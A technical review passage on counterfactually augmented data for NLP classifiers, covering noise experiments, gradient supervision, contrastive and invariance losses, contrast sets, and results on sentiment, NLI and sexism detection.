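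The causal direction between text and label also affects what can be guaranteed about a model's performance in new domains. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies models whose predictions stay the same when a spurious attribute and any text that depends on it change. An example is a model that predicts a film's star rating and ignores whether the review mentions a comedy actor or a romantic one. If the label causes the text, the best such model in the training domain is also the best such model in any domain where only the spurious association differs. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the guarantee needs extra assumptions, because a hidden common cause could otherwise change how the text itself relates to the votes.

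*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) gives a related proof that does not assume linearity, for edits that change the spurious attribute and keep the label. If each edit produces exactly the text that would have existed with a different value of that attribute, a classifier's expected error on the augmented data equals its expected error on data without confounding. If the edits are inexact, the two errors differ by at most an amount that depends on how far the edited texts are from the correct ones. Human edits are surely inexact, and the proof provides no way to measure by how much.

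### Replacing the edited words with noise

The linear model suggests an experiment in which noise is added to either causal or spurious features. Noise on causal features should make a model rely more on spurious ones, lowering its accuracy in both the training domain and new domains. Noise on spurious features should also lower accuracy in the training domain, but it should make the model rely more on causal features, as the third row of the table above shows. This should improve accuracy in new domains, at least compared with adding noise to causal features.

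Kaushik and colleagues tested this with the random-word experiment mentioned earlier. They replaced either the edited spans or the remaining words of the 1,707 original training reviews in steps of 10%, trained classifiers five times at each step, and tested them on intact texts. The classifiers included a recurrent network, BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier over weighted word counts. The accuracies below, in percent, are for complete replacement.

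| Classifier | Words replaced in training | Original IMDb reviews | Revised IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| SVM | Edited spans | 76.7 | 17.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | All other words | 78.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| Recurrent network | None | 81.5 | 49.4 | 71.2 |
| Recurrent network | Edited spans | 63.8 | 29.7 | 46.4 |
| Recurrent network | All other words | 71.7 | 66.1 | 75.4 |
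| BERT | None | 87.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| BERT | Edited spans | 69.0 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| BERT | All other words | 71.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |

The SVM's results match the prediction. Its accuracy on IMDb fell by 10 or 11 points whether the edited spans or the rest of the text was random. On Yelp, its accuracy fell by 28.4 points when the edited spans were random (the 28.7 given earlier comes from the paper's text, and 28.4 from its detailed figures), but rose slightly when the rest was random. The recurrent network followed the same pattern, gaining 4.2 points on Yelp when the rest was random.

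The SVM's accuracy on revised reviews was 17.1%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. An original and its revision have opposite labels, so a model that relied only on their shared words would get exactly one of the two right, and its accuracies on the two test sets would add up to 100%. The SVM's accuracies add up to 93.8%. Without usable edited spans in training, it seems to have relied almost entirely on words associated with the wrong label for the revised reviews.

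BERT does not fit the strong form of the prediction, which is that randomising the unedited words should raise accuracy. Doing so lowered its Yelp accuracy by 13.6 points. Randomising the edited spans lowered it by 31.4 points, so the weaker prediction, that randomising the edited spans does more harm, still holds.

The edited spans are shorter than the rest of the review, which makes complete replacement an uneven comparison. If they make up a fifth of a review, randomising the same number of words elsewhere would affect only a quarter of the remaining text. BERT scored 85.3% on Yelp with 20% of the remaining words randomised and 85.1% with 30%, slightly more than without any noise. Its accuracy fell below the noise-free score only when 40% or more were randomised. At complete replacement, BERT was training on texts made up mostly of random words, which could lower its accuracy for reasons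 unrelated to causal features.

### Human highlights, attention and saliency

Words that people highlight as evidence should behave like edited words if both mark causal features. The researchers repeated the test on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues' annotators had highlighted. The SVM started at 76.2% on Yelp and fell to 59.3% with random highlights and 61.6% with everything else random, which is hardly a difference. Longformer, a transformer for long texts, showed the pattern more clearly. It fell from 88.6% to 62.2% in the first case and to 84.7% in the second. (The paper's text describes the second change as a gain, but the detailed results show a loss.)

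For NLI, the researchers used SNLI pairs with at least ten highlighted tokens. No neutral pairs qualified, so BERT only had to distinguish entailment from contradiction. Noise in the highlighted words lowered its accuracy on four out-of-distribution test sets by 21.3 to 31.5 points, compared with 2.3 to 5.5 points for noise in the other words. But many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words, so the comparison was uneven again, this time in favour of the theory. In a subsample where the two amounts were similar, the difference shrank. On one set of pairs from other genres, noise lowered accuracy by 19.5 points when it was in the highlighted words and by 12.2 when it was in the other words.

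The researchers also tried two automatic ways of choosing the important words in the IMDb reviews. One used the attention weights of a recurrent network, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. The other used gradient-based saliency, which estimates how strongly each word influences a model's output. The table gives percent accuracy on Yelp after complete replacement.

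| How the words were chosen | SVM, chosen words random | SVM, other words random | BERT, chosen words random | BERT, other words random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 51.5 | 81.4 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Attention | 75.9 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Saliency | 72.2 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 53.1 |

For the SVM, attention made almost no difference, and saliency produced a weaker version of the human pattern. For BERT, the pattern reversed with both methods, since noise did more harm in the words they had not chosen. People evidently identified something these methods missed, but it is harder to judge how much, because the effect of the noise also depends on how many words each method chooses.

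These results leave room to doubt the causal explanation. Editors mostly change opinion words, which are useful in almost any kind of review, so training without them should hurt performance on Yelp whether or not there is a hidden common cause. The gains from randomising the other words are better evidence, but they are small, and BERT's disappear under heavy noise. Kaushik and colleagues also point out that a spurious association can survive in a new domain. A link between genre and sentiment in book reviews might fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks. This is reasonable, but it means that a missing gain doesn't count strongly against the theory. Kaushik and colleagues call the test "speculative" in their abstract.

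### Training without the edited words

In their first study, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited spans instead of randomising them. The SVM and two other simple classifiers scored between 57.8% and 60.2%, compared with between 74.9% and 80.0% when trained on complete reviews. BERT fell from 87.4% to 49.2%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the noise test. Replacing the edited spans with random words should give a classifier no more information about the label than deleting them, yet the SVM scored 76.7% with random words and 57.8% with the spans deleted, and BERT scored 69.0% and 49.2%. The two papers may have marked the edited words differently or tuned the classifiers differently. The SVM trained on the complete originals also scores 87.8% in the noise test but 80.0% elsewhere in the same paper. Both experiments indicate that the unedited text contains some signal about the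 label, but the amount differs widely between them.

### From the linear model to real text

In the linear model, the causal and spurious features are separate numbers, so an editor can change one without changing the other. Features of a real review are not so neatly separated. An editor who changes "hilarious" to "dull" may also change the tone, length or implied genre, and the word "not" can be both an artifact and part of the meaning. Kaushik and colleagues "freely acknowledge the speculative nature of this analysis" and concede that closing the gap between messy text and their neatly separated variables will take more theory and experiments. They offer the model as a useful abstraction that makes two very different views of editing precise and suggests hypotheses to test, and they do not claim that it fully accounts for CAD.

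## Training methods that use the link between original and edit

The usual way to train on CAD is to combine the originals and revisions into one training set and train on them like any other labelled texts, as Kaushik and colleagues did. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss does not depend on which revision came from which original.

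Plain mixing still benefits from the pairs, as a small example shows. Suppose a film review is described by two numbers, where x₁ is the opinion, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and x₂ is 1 if the review mentions horror and −1 if it doesn't. A negative horror review is (−1, 1), and its positive revision is (1, 1). A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability p that the review is positive. With y = 1 for positive and y = 0 for negative, each training step adds a multiple of (y − p)·x to the weights. If both weights start at zero, p is 0.5, so the original contributes (0.5, −0.5) and the revision contributes (0.5, 0.5). The sum is (1, 0), which raises the weight on opinion and leaves the weight on horror at zero.

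The contributions cancel immediately only if both texts are in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single training step. Shuffling usually separates them, so w₂ moves one way and later back. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept each pair in the same batch without changing the loss. BERT's average OOD accuracy rose from 86.3% to 86.6% in sentiment analysis and from 52.7% to 53.5% in NLI. T5, another pre-trained transformer, did slightly worse in NLI, so keeping pairs together does not reliably help by itself.

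### Gradient supervision

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that shuffling destroys valuable information. They represent the original and its revision as vectors x and x′, for instance by averaging the vectors of their words, and subtract one from the other:

ĝ = x′ − x.

This is the direction in which the input has to move for the label to change. The model has a direction of its own, the gradient of its output f with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓf(x), along which a small change in the input raises the output fastest. Gradient supervision penalises the angle between the two:

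L_GS = 1 − (g · ĝ) / (‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so L_GS is 0 when they are the same, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ·L_GS, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the horror review, ĝ is (2, 0). Suppose the classifier's weights are (1, −0.5). It scores the original at −1.5 and the revision at 0.5, so it classifies both correctly. But it scores a mildly positive horror review at (0.4, 1) as −0.1, and so misclassifies it as negative. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so the cosine is 2 / (√1.25 · 2) ≈ 0.89 and the loss is about 0.11. The loss reaches zero only when w₂ is zero and w₁ is positive. Cross-entropy would also tend to shrink w₂, because the model is less confident about the revision than about the original, but gradient supervision penalises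 the wrong direction directly. In a deep network, many different boundaries can separate the same training texts, and the extra loss favours those that cross the line from an original to its revision at right angles.

If the original is positive and the revision negative, ĝ points towards the negative class, so one has to reverse it before comparing it with the gradient of a "positive" score. This step isn't explicit in the published formula. With more than two classes, the researchers supervise only the gradient of the correct class. The method requires two extra backward passes through the network for each batch.

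Their justification is a first-order approximation, f(x′) ≈ f(x) + g · (x′ − x). For a gradient g of a given size, the output changes most between the two texts when g points along x′ − x. The approximation is good when the texts' vectors are close together. A small edit doesn't guarantee this, because replacing a single word can change a short text's vector a lot.

### What gradient supervision gained

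Teney and colleagues deliberately used simple models. Both average word vectors, then apply a linear classifier for sentiment or a small network for NLI. The table gives percent accuracy. The last column is for the NLI model, which was trained on the revised SNLI pairs and tested on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from speech, fiction and government reports.

| Training | Original IMDb | Revised IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MultiNLI |
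|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Plain mixing | 82.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| Gradient supervision | 83.8 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| Gradient supervision, random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

Gradient supervision beat plain mixing on every test set, though its 0.8-point lead on Amazon is about the size of the sampling error for 2,000 test reviews. For the sentiment model, the researchers cut each text to 32 tokens, while the film reviews run to more than 300, so the cut may have removed many of the edits.

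The control with random pairs is less conclusive than it looks. It ruined the sentiment classifier, but λ was 20 there, and pushing the gradient that strongly in arbitrary directions would probably ruin any classifier. In NLI, where λ was only 0.01, random pairs recovered 3.3 of the 4.4 points that gradient supervision gained over plain mixing on MultiNLI. Much of that gain may therefore come from constraining the gradient, whatever the direction.

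The best evidence for the pairs comes from images. Teney and colleagues trained a model to list the objects in photographs, using copies of the photographs from which a program had erased an object. Plain mixing scored 56.0 (mean average precision, out of 100) on edited photographs with combinations of objects that never occurred in training, compared with 57.7 for gradient supervision and 56.1 for random pairs. They also tried visual question answering, with counterfactuals made by hiding the parts of an image that people had looked at to answer. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 46.8% on a test set where the opening words of a question no longer predict the usual answer, and fell from 63.3% to 62.4% on questions like those in training.

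### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss acts on the model's internal representations of texts, pulling together texts that have the same label and pushing apart texts that have different ones. For each text i in a batch, Qiu and colleagues take another text p with the same label and compute

−log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / ( exp(s_ip/τ) + Σₙ exp(s_in/τ) ) ],

averaged over all such p. Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum runs over every text n with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the most similar texts dominate. One of the texts in the sum is i's own revision.

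Suppose τ is 0.5 and a review has similarity 0.5 to another review with the same label, 0.9 to its own revision, and 0.1 to an unrelated review with the opposite label. The loss is 1.30, mainly because of the revision. If training lowers the similarity between the review and its revision to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64. The two texts differ in only a few words, so the model can lower their similarity only by giving those words more influence on the representation.

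PairCFR combines this loss with cross-entropy and keeps each pair in the same batch. Qiu and colleagues argue that training on CAD with cross-entropy makes a model focus on the edited words, and that unrelated reviews, which differ from the original in many ways, force it to use other features as well. As they increased the batch size, accuracy rose and then levelled off or dropped slightly, which fits their view that too many unrelated texts obscure the effect of the edits.

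The NLI result depends on whether the contrastive loss includes neutral pairs. Without them, BERT averaged 55.6% on the OOD test sets, which Qiu and colleagues report as their main result. Including them lowered the average to 53.9%, only 0.4 points more than with paired batches and cross-entropy alone. The researchers suggest that neutral pairs have too little in common to be grouped together. *SALAD* (2025), which uses a language model's edits as the texts to push away, also leaves neutral pairs out. Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, use generated sentence pairs in a similar way and report gains on both revised and general NLI test sets.

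### Invariance constraints

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ECF, a method that adds two penalties to cross-entropy. The first treats originals and revisions as separate environments and encourages the model to use features that predict the label equally well in both, an approach known as invariant risk minimisation. It multiplies the model's output by a number ω, set to 1, and penalises the model if changing ω would lower the loss in either environment. A classifier that relies on the word "horror" would have a lower loss with a larger ω in the originals, where the word predicts bad reviews, and with a smaller ω in the revisions, where it predicts good ones.

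Fan and colleagues want this penalty to help the model recover causal features that the editor didn't change. Their reasoning uses a linear model with three groups of features, which are edited causal, unedited causal and spurious. If each group is equally informative, the ideal classifier gives them weights of (1, 1, 0), in that order. Training on the originals gives (1, 1, 1), and training on CAD gives (1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity to the ideal weights is 0.82 for the originals and 0.71 for CAD, but 0.87 for the average of the two classifiers, (1, 0.5, 0.5).

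The average is closer to the ideal, but it also restores half the weight on the spurious features. A deeper problem for the argument is that in this model an unedited causal feature behaves exactly like a spurious one. Both predict the label in the originals and the opposite label in the revisions, so a penalty that compares these two environments cannot keep one and drop the other. Any real gain must come from something the model leaves out, and the researchers call the model's assumptions too idealistic.

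The second penalty uses individual pairs. It splits each text's representation into a part that affects the prediction and a part at right angles to it that doesn't. It then penalises the squared distance between the original's second part and the revision's. The idea is that whatever doesn't affect the prediction should be the same in both texts. On three sets of reviews from outside the training data, the two penalties together raised BERT's average accuracy from 88.4% with plain mixing to 90.1%, and RoBERTa's from 91.6% to 93.0%. On MultiNLI, the gains were 1.2 and 1.7 points.

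### The methods side by side

Qiu and colleagues trained models with each of these methods on the human-edited IMDb and SNLI data and averaged the results over several runs. The table gives average OOD accuracy in percent. The sentiment tests use Amazon, Yelp and Twitter texts and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The NLI tests use MultiNLI and three sets that test negation, spelling errors and word overlap.

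| Method | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss without edits | 85.75 | 52.44 | 89.27 | 65.93 |
| Plain mixing | 86.34 | 52.69 | 87.65 | 63.82 |
| Gradient supervision | 86.61 | 54.20 | 88.15 | 65.06 |
| ECF | 86.25 | 54.76 | 89.00 | 64.74 |
| PairCFR | 87.66 | 55.59 | 89.87 | 66.78 |

Using the pairs usually helps, by between a fraction of a point and three points. ECF's advantage for BERT in sentiment analysis disappears in this comparison. PairCFR scores highest throughout, which is unsurprising because its own developers ran the comparison. For RoBERTa, however, a contrastive loss on ordinary examples and their back-translations (texts translated into another language and back) beats plain mixing by about two points and comes within a point of PairCFR. Much of PairCFR's gain on that model may therefore come from the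 contrastive loss rather than the edits. Several of the figures for T5 match RoBERTa's down to the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error.

### Using pairs to label new edits

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the pairing of original and edit before the final training. A program can generate thousands of edits, but nobody knows which of them flip the label. So they train a second classifier, with ordinary cross-entropy loss, to predict the edited text's label from the original, its label and the edited text. This classifier can learn, for example, that inserting "supposed to be" before praise often reverses the verdict.

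People labelled only 100 edits, and the pairwise classifier labelled about 900 more. The researchers then used standard fine-tuning to train a RoBERTa sentiment model on all of them. The error rate on Amazon reviews was 20.0% without any edits and 20.5% when the original sentiment model labelled the edits. It fell to 18.1% with the pairwise classifier, to 17.2% when that classifier also saw the sentiment model's predictions, and to 12.9% when the generator concentrated on edits whose labels were uncertain. The choice of edits therefore reduced the error rate more than the pairwise labels did.

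### Tests on large language models

Evidence for these methods on current language models is thin. Qiu and colleagues used only base-sized models and left larger ones to future work, and *COFFEQA* (2026) still reports that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received "limited attention". However, in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), GPT-4o makes the smallest change that flips a sentence's sentiment label, and the edited sentences help a smaller model learn to imitate a larger one.

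Other recent work on large models mostly uses pairs whose correct answer stays the same. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trains reasoning models to give the same safe response when formatting cues change, and penalises drops in the probability of that response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts, labelled by whether demographic details affect what a correct response requires. When they don't, it equalises the expected rewards for the two prompts during reinforcement learning. *DynaCF* (2026) applies a related idea to preference losses. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by averaging a model's predictions over edits that change the suspected spurious feature. It reports accuracy close to that of models fine-tuned on balanced data.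 Unlike CAD, these methods require someone to name the spurious feature in advance, so their results provide little evidence about gradient supervision or PairCFR.

### Limits inherited from the edits

Suppose the horror review also criticises the acting, and the editor leaves that criticism in place. With acting as a third feature, the original is (−1, 1, −1), the revision is (1, 1, −1), and the difference is (2, 0, 0). Gradient supervision then pushes the weights on acting and horror towards zero in the same way. In a contrastive batch, unrelated reviews can restore some weight to acting, but they can also restore weight to horror because they differ in genre too.

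Careless edits cause a different error. If the editor also tones down the horror, so that x₂ falls from 1 to 0.5, the difference in the two-feature example becomes (2, −0.5). The gradient loss is then zero only when w₂ is −0.25 times w₁, so training pushes the model to treat horror as a fault.

A better loss function can't make up for types of edit missing from the training data. When Balashankar and colleagues withheld all negation edits from both classifiers, the error rate on such edits rose from 2.2% to 11.2%, and for edits to quantifiers such as "many" it rose from 1.8% to 13.0%. Joshi and He found the same dependence when edits were simply mixed into the training data. With the amount of data fixed, models trained on more types of edit did better on MultiNLI.

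## Accuracy on edited test sets and in new domains

How much a model gains from CAD depends on what it is tested on. Researchers use four kinds of test:

- Original test examples come from the same source as the original training examples and have the same artifacts.
- Revised test examples are edited versions of the original test examples. The same crowd workers wrote them, under the same instructions as the edits used for training.
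- Contrast sets are also edited test examples, but experts write them, and nobody trains on edits of the same kind.
- New domains supply unedited texts from another source, as in the tests of OOD accuracy.

A model can gain a lot on one of these tests and lose accuracy on another.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues start from a test example x, which they call the pivot. The texts x′ within a small distance ε of x, together with their correct labels y′, show where the label changes near x. A contrast set C(x) is any sample of these texts, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. In practice, experts judge what counts as a small edit rather than calculating the distance.

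Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model labels every example correctly, including the original. A classifier that judges film reviews only by genre gets exactly one review right in each edited pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Random guessing would give 25% consistency.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested each with a model that was at or near the best available in 2020. The scores below are out of 100 and use each dataset's own measure, either accuracy or overlap with the correct answer.

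| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
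| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref: questions that depend on pronouns | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English: what does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the contrast sets. The consistency figures are hard to compare across datasets because the sets differ in size. Each IMDb set has one edited review, while a BoolQ set has nearly five edited questions on average, which gives the model more chances to fail.

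On IMDb, BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. If it had never misclassified both members of a pair, its consistency would have been 78%, the lowest these error rates allow. Its actual consistency was close to that, so nearly all its errors came from giving both versions the same label, although the edit had changed the correct one.

In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark handled both versions of such sentences correctly in only 17.3% of cases. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relies on whether "demanded" or "talks" usually goes with "with", and ignores the rest of the phrase.

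Harder examples explain some of these drops. On Quoref, human scores also fell on the contrast sets, from 95.2 to 88.4, though the model's score fell more than twice as much. On IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, human scores fell by about a point or less.

Contrast sets can show that a model fails near a given example, but not that it handles every nearby text correctly, because nobody can write them all out. Gardner and colleagues also keep contrast sets out of training, since a model that trains on similar edits could learn new shortcuts from them. A model trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) has already seen edits like those in the revised test sets, so it could use such shortcuts to score well on them.

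### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues tested their sentiment classifiers on original reviews and on revised versions of them. The table gives percent accuracy for three of the classifiers, first on the original reviews and then on the revised ones. The Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network that reads each text in both directions.

| Training data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
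| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414 reviews) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

When trained only on original reviews, the Bi-LSTM is 79.3% accurate on original reviews but 55.7% accurate on revised ones, not much better than guessing. Adding the revisions to its training data raises these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%. BERT improves less, from 87.4% and 82.2% to 88.5% and 95.1%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training may have exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns didn't hold.

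Adding the revisions doubles the amount of training data, so it is fairer to compare the mixed set with 3,400 originals. On that comparison, BERT's accuracy rises 9.0 points on revised reviews and falls 1.7 points on originals. With 488 test reviews, that loss could easily be due to chance. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy rises on both tests.

Training on many more ordinary reviews doesn't have the same effect. With 19,000 originals, the Bi-LSTM gets 68.0% of the revised reviews right, compared with 92.0% when it is trained on 1,707 originals and their revisions. Adding the revisions to the 19,000 originals raises its accuracy only to 79.5%. The counting argument predicts this, since about nine in ten of those originals have no revision to balance them. But BERT reaches 93.9% with the same combined data, so it seems to need fewer revisions.

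### Familiarity with the editors' style

The gains on revised reviews are probably inflated. The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the revisions for both training and testing, and a model can learn how those workers write.

The SVM scores in the table suggest that revised reviews are easier to classify than originals. An SVM trained only on revisions classifies 91.2% of revised reviews correctly, while one trained on the same number of originals classifies only 80.0% of originals correctly. A spurious correlation like the one between "horror" and bad reviews should be about equally strong in both sets but reversed, so it can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that workers use a narrower and blunter vocabulary than critics, with plenty of "great", "best" and "amazing". The SVM trained on revisions classifies only 58.3% of the original reviews correctly,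 so most of what it learned doesn't help it classify them.

*SALAD* reports an extreme case in the detection of sexist messages. RoBERTa-large scored 49.2% on revised messages when trained only on originals, and 91.8% when trained on human edits as well. Adding the edits raised its accuracy on statements from another source only from 81.0% to 83.1%. If the gain of nearly 43 points on revised messages had come mainly from better detection of sexism in general, more of it should have carried over to the other source.

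A model's failure on revised texts is informative when the model has never seen an edited example, as with the Bi-LSTM trained on originals. A high score after training on similar edits is much weaker evidence of what the model has learned, and new domains are a better test.

### Sentiment in new domains

Kaushik and colleagues tested the film review classifiers on Twitter posts, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of products from six categories, including appliances, magazines and software. Each entry gives two accuracies in percent, the first after training on 3,400 originals and the second after training on a mix of originals and revisions totaling 3,400. Naive Bayes is another simple word-counting classifier, and ELMo is a pre-trained recurrent model slightly older than BERT.

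| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rises in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 is about seven points. BERT gains 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp. Only ELMo on Amazon loses accuracy, by 0.7 points. Nobody edited these test texts, so the models can't have gained by recognising the editors' style.

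This is the original study's best evidence for CAD. However, as in the noise test, the opinion words that editors change are useful in all the new domains. The comparison also uses at most 3,400 reviews, although ordinary film reviews are plentiful and BERT did better on both original and revised reviews when trained on 19,000 of them.

*SALAD* (2025) reports less favourable results. Its developers trained RoBERTa-large on the same film reviews, tested it on Yelp, tweets, food reviews and the film sentences in SST-2, and averaged three runs. EDA, one of the comparison methods, makes a random change to each text, such as swapping in a synonym or deleting a word, and keeps the label. Accuracies are in percent.

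| Training data | Yelp | Food reviews | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 94.9 | 95.2 | 79.4 | 73.0 |
| Originals and human edits | 92.2 | 94.3 | 88.7 | 80.7 |
| Originals and EDA copies | 95.3 | 95.4 | 89.7 | 81.2 |

Human edits improved accuracy a lot on short texts and reduced it slightly on longer reviews. But randomly edited copies, which also double the training set and take almost no effort to make, did better on all four tests. The margins were small on SST-2 and tweets, so these results are not strong evidence that human edits are worse than random ones. However, most of the gain over training on originals alone may have come from having twice as many texts. The developers had little reason to favour either method, since both were only baselines for their own.

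### Natural language inference

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT separately on revised premises and revised hypotheses. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| Revised premises (3,300) | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| Revised hypotheses (3,300) | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
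| Originals and all revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

BERT scores 67.1% on revised pairs when trained on 8,300 pairs that include the revisions. It scores 55.4% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 64.3% when trained on 500,000. On the original test, it scores 4.3 points lower when trained with the revisions than when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

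The advantage over the model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs comes entirely from the revised premises. On revised hypotheses, that model is ahead by 4.7 points.

Revised premises are hard for a model that relies on artifacts in the hypothesis, and simple arithmetic shows how hard. Take a classifier that sees only hypotheses. Each original hypothesis appears twice in the revised-premise test, once with each of the two labels that it did not have originally. If the classifier predicted the original label correctly, it must now be wrong both times. If it predicted the original label wrongly, its answer now matches exactly one of the two new labels. A classifier that gets 69.0% of the originals right should therefore get

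(1 − 0.690) / 2 = 15.5%

of the revised-premise pairs right. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only network, trained on 500,000 pairs, got 15.4%, where guessing would give about 33%. A low score on this test is therefore a fairly direct sign that a model depends on the hypothesis alone, and BERT's rise from 44.6% to 64.6% suggests that CAD reduced that dependence.

BERT's gains from training on one kind of edit carried over poorly to the other. After training on revised premises, it scored 66.3% on revised premises but only 50.1% on revised hypotheses, below the 59.5% it scored after training on half as many original examples. Training on revised hypotheses raised accuracy on revised premises from 39.7% to 47.4%, still far below 66.3%. If both kinds of edit taught BERT how a premise relates to a hypothesis, training on one should have helped more with the other.

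Kaushik and colleagues did not test their NLI models in new domains. Huang and colleagues later did so with RoBERTa and found that training on the revised examples had no advantage over training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. In *SALAD*, adding the human edits to the training data lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on two difficult subsets of MultiNLI, from 73.3% to 71.7% on one and from 74.0% to 71.5% on the other. The model's accuracy on revised SNLI pairs rose by 1.7 points.

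### Sexism and hate speech

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), Sen, Samory and colleagues compared classifiers for sentiment with those for sexism and hate speech, where mistakes can silence people or leave abuse in place. They replaced half of each training set with edited texts, keeping its size fixed. For sexism they replaced only a quarter, because that dataset only has edits from sexist to not sexist. They left edited texts out of every test set so that training on the edits would not inflate the scores.

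They measured performance with macro-F1. For one class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of the texts assigned to the class that belong there, and recall R is the share of the texts in the class that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task and classifier | Same domain, no edits | Same domain, with edits | New domain, no edits | New domain, with edits |
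|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

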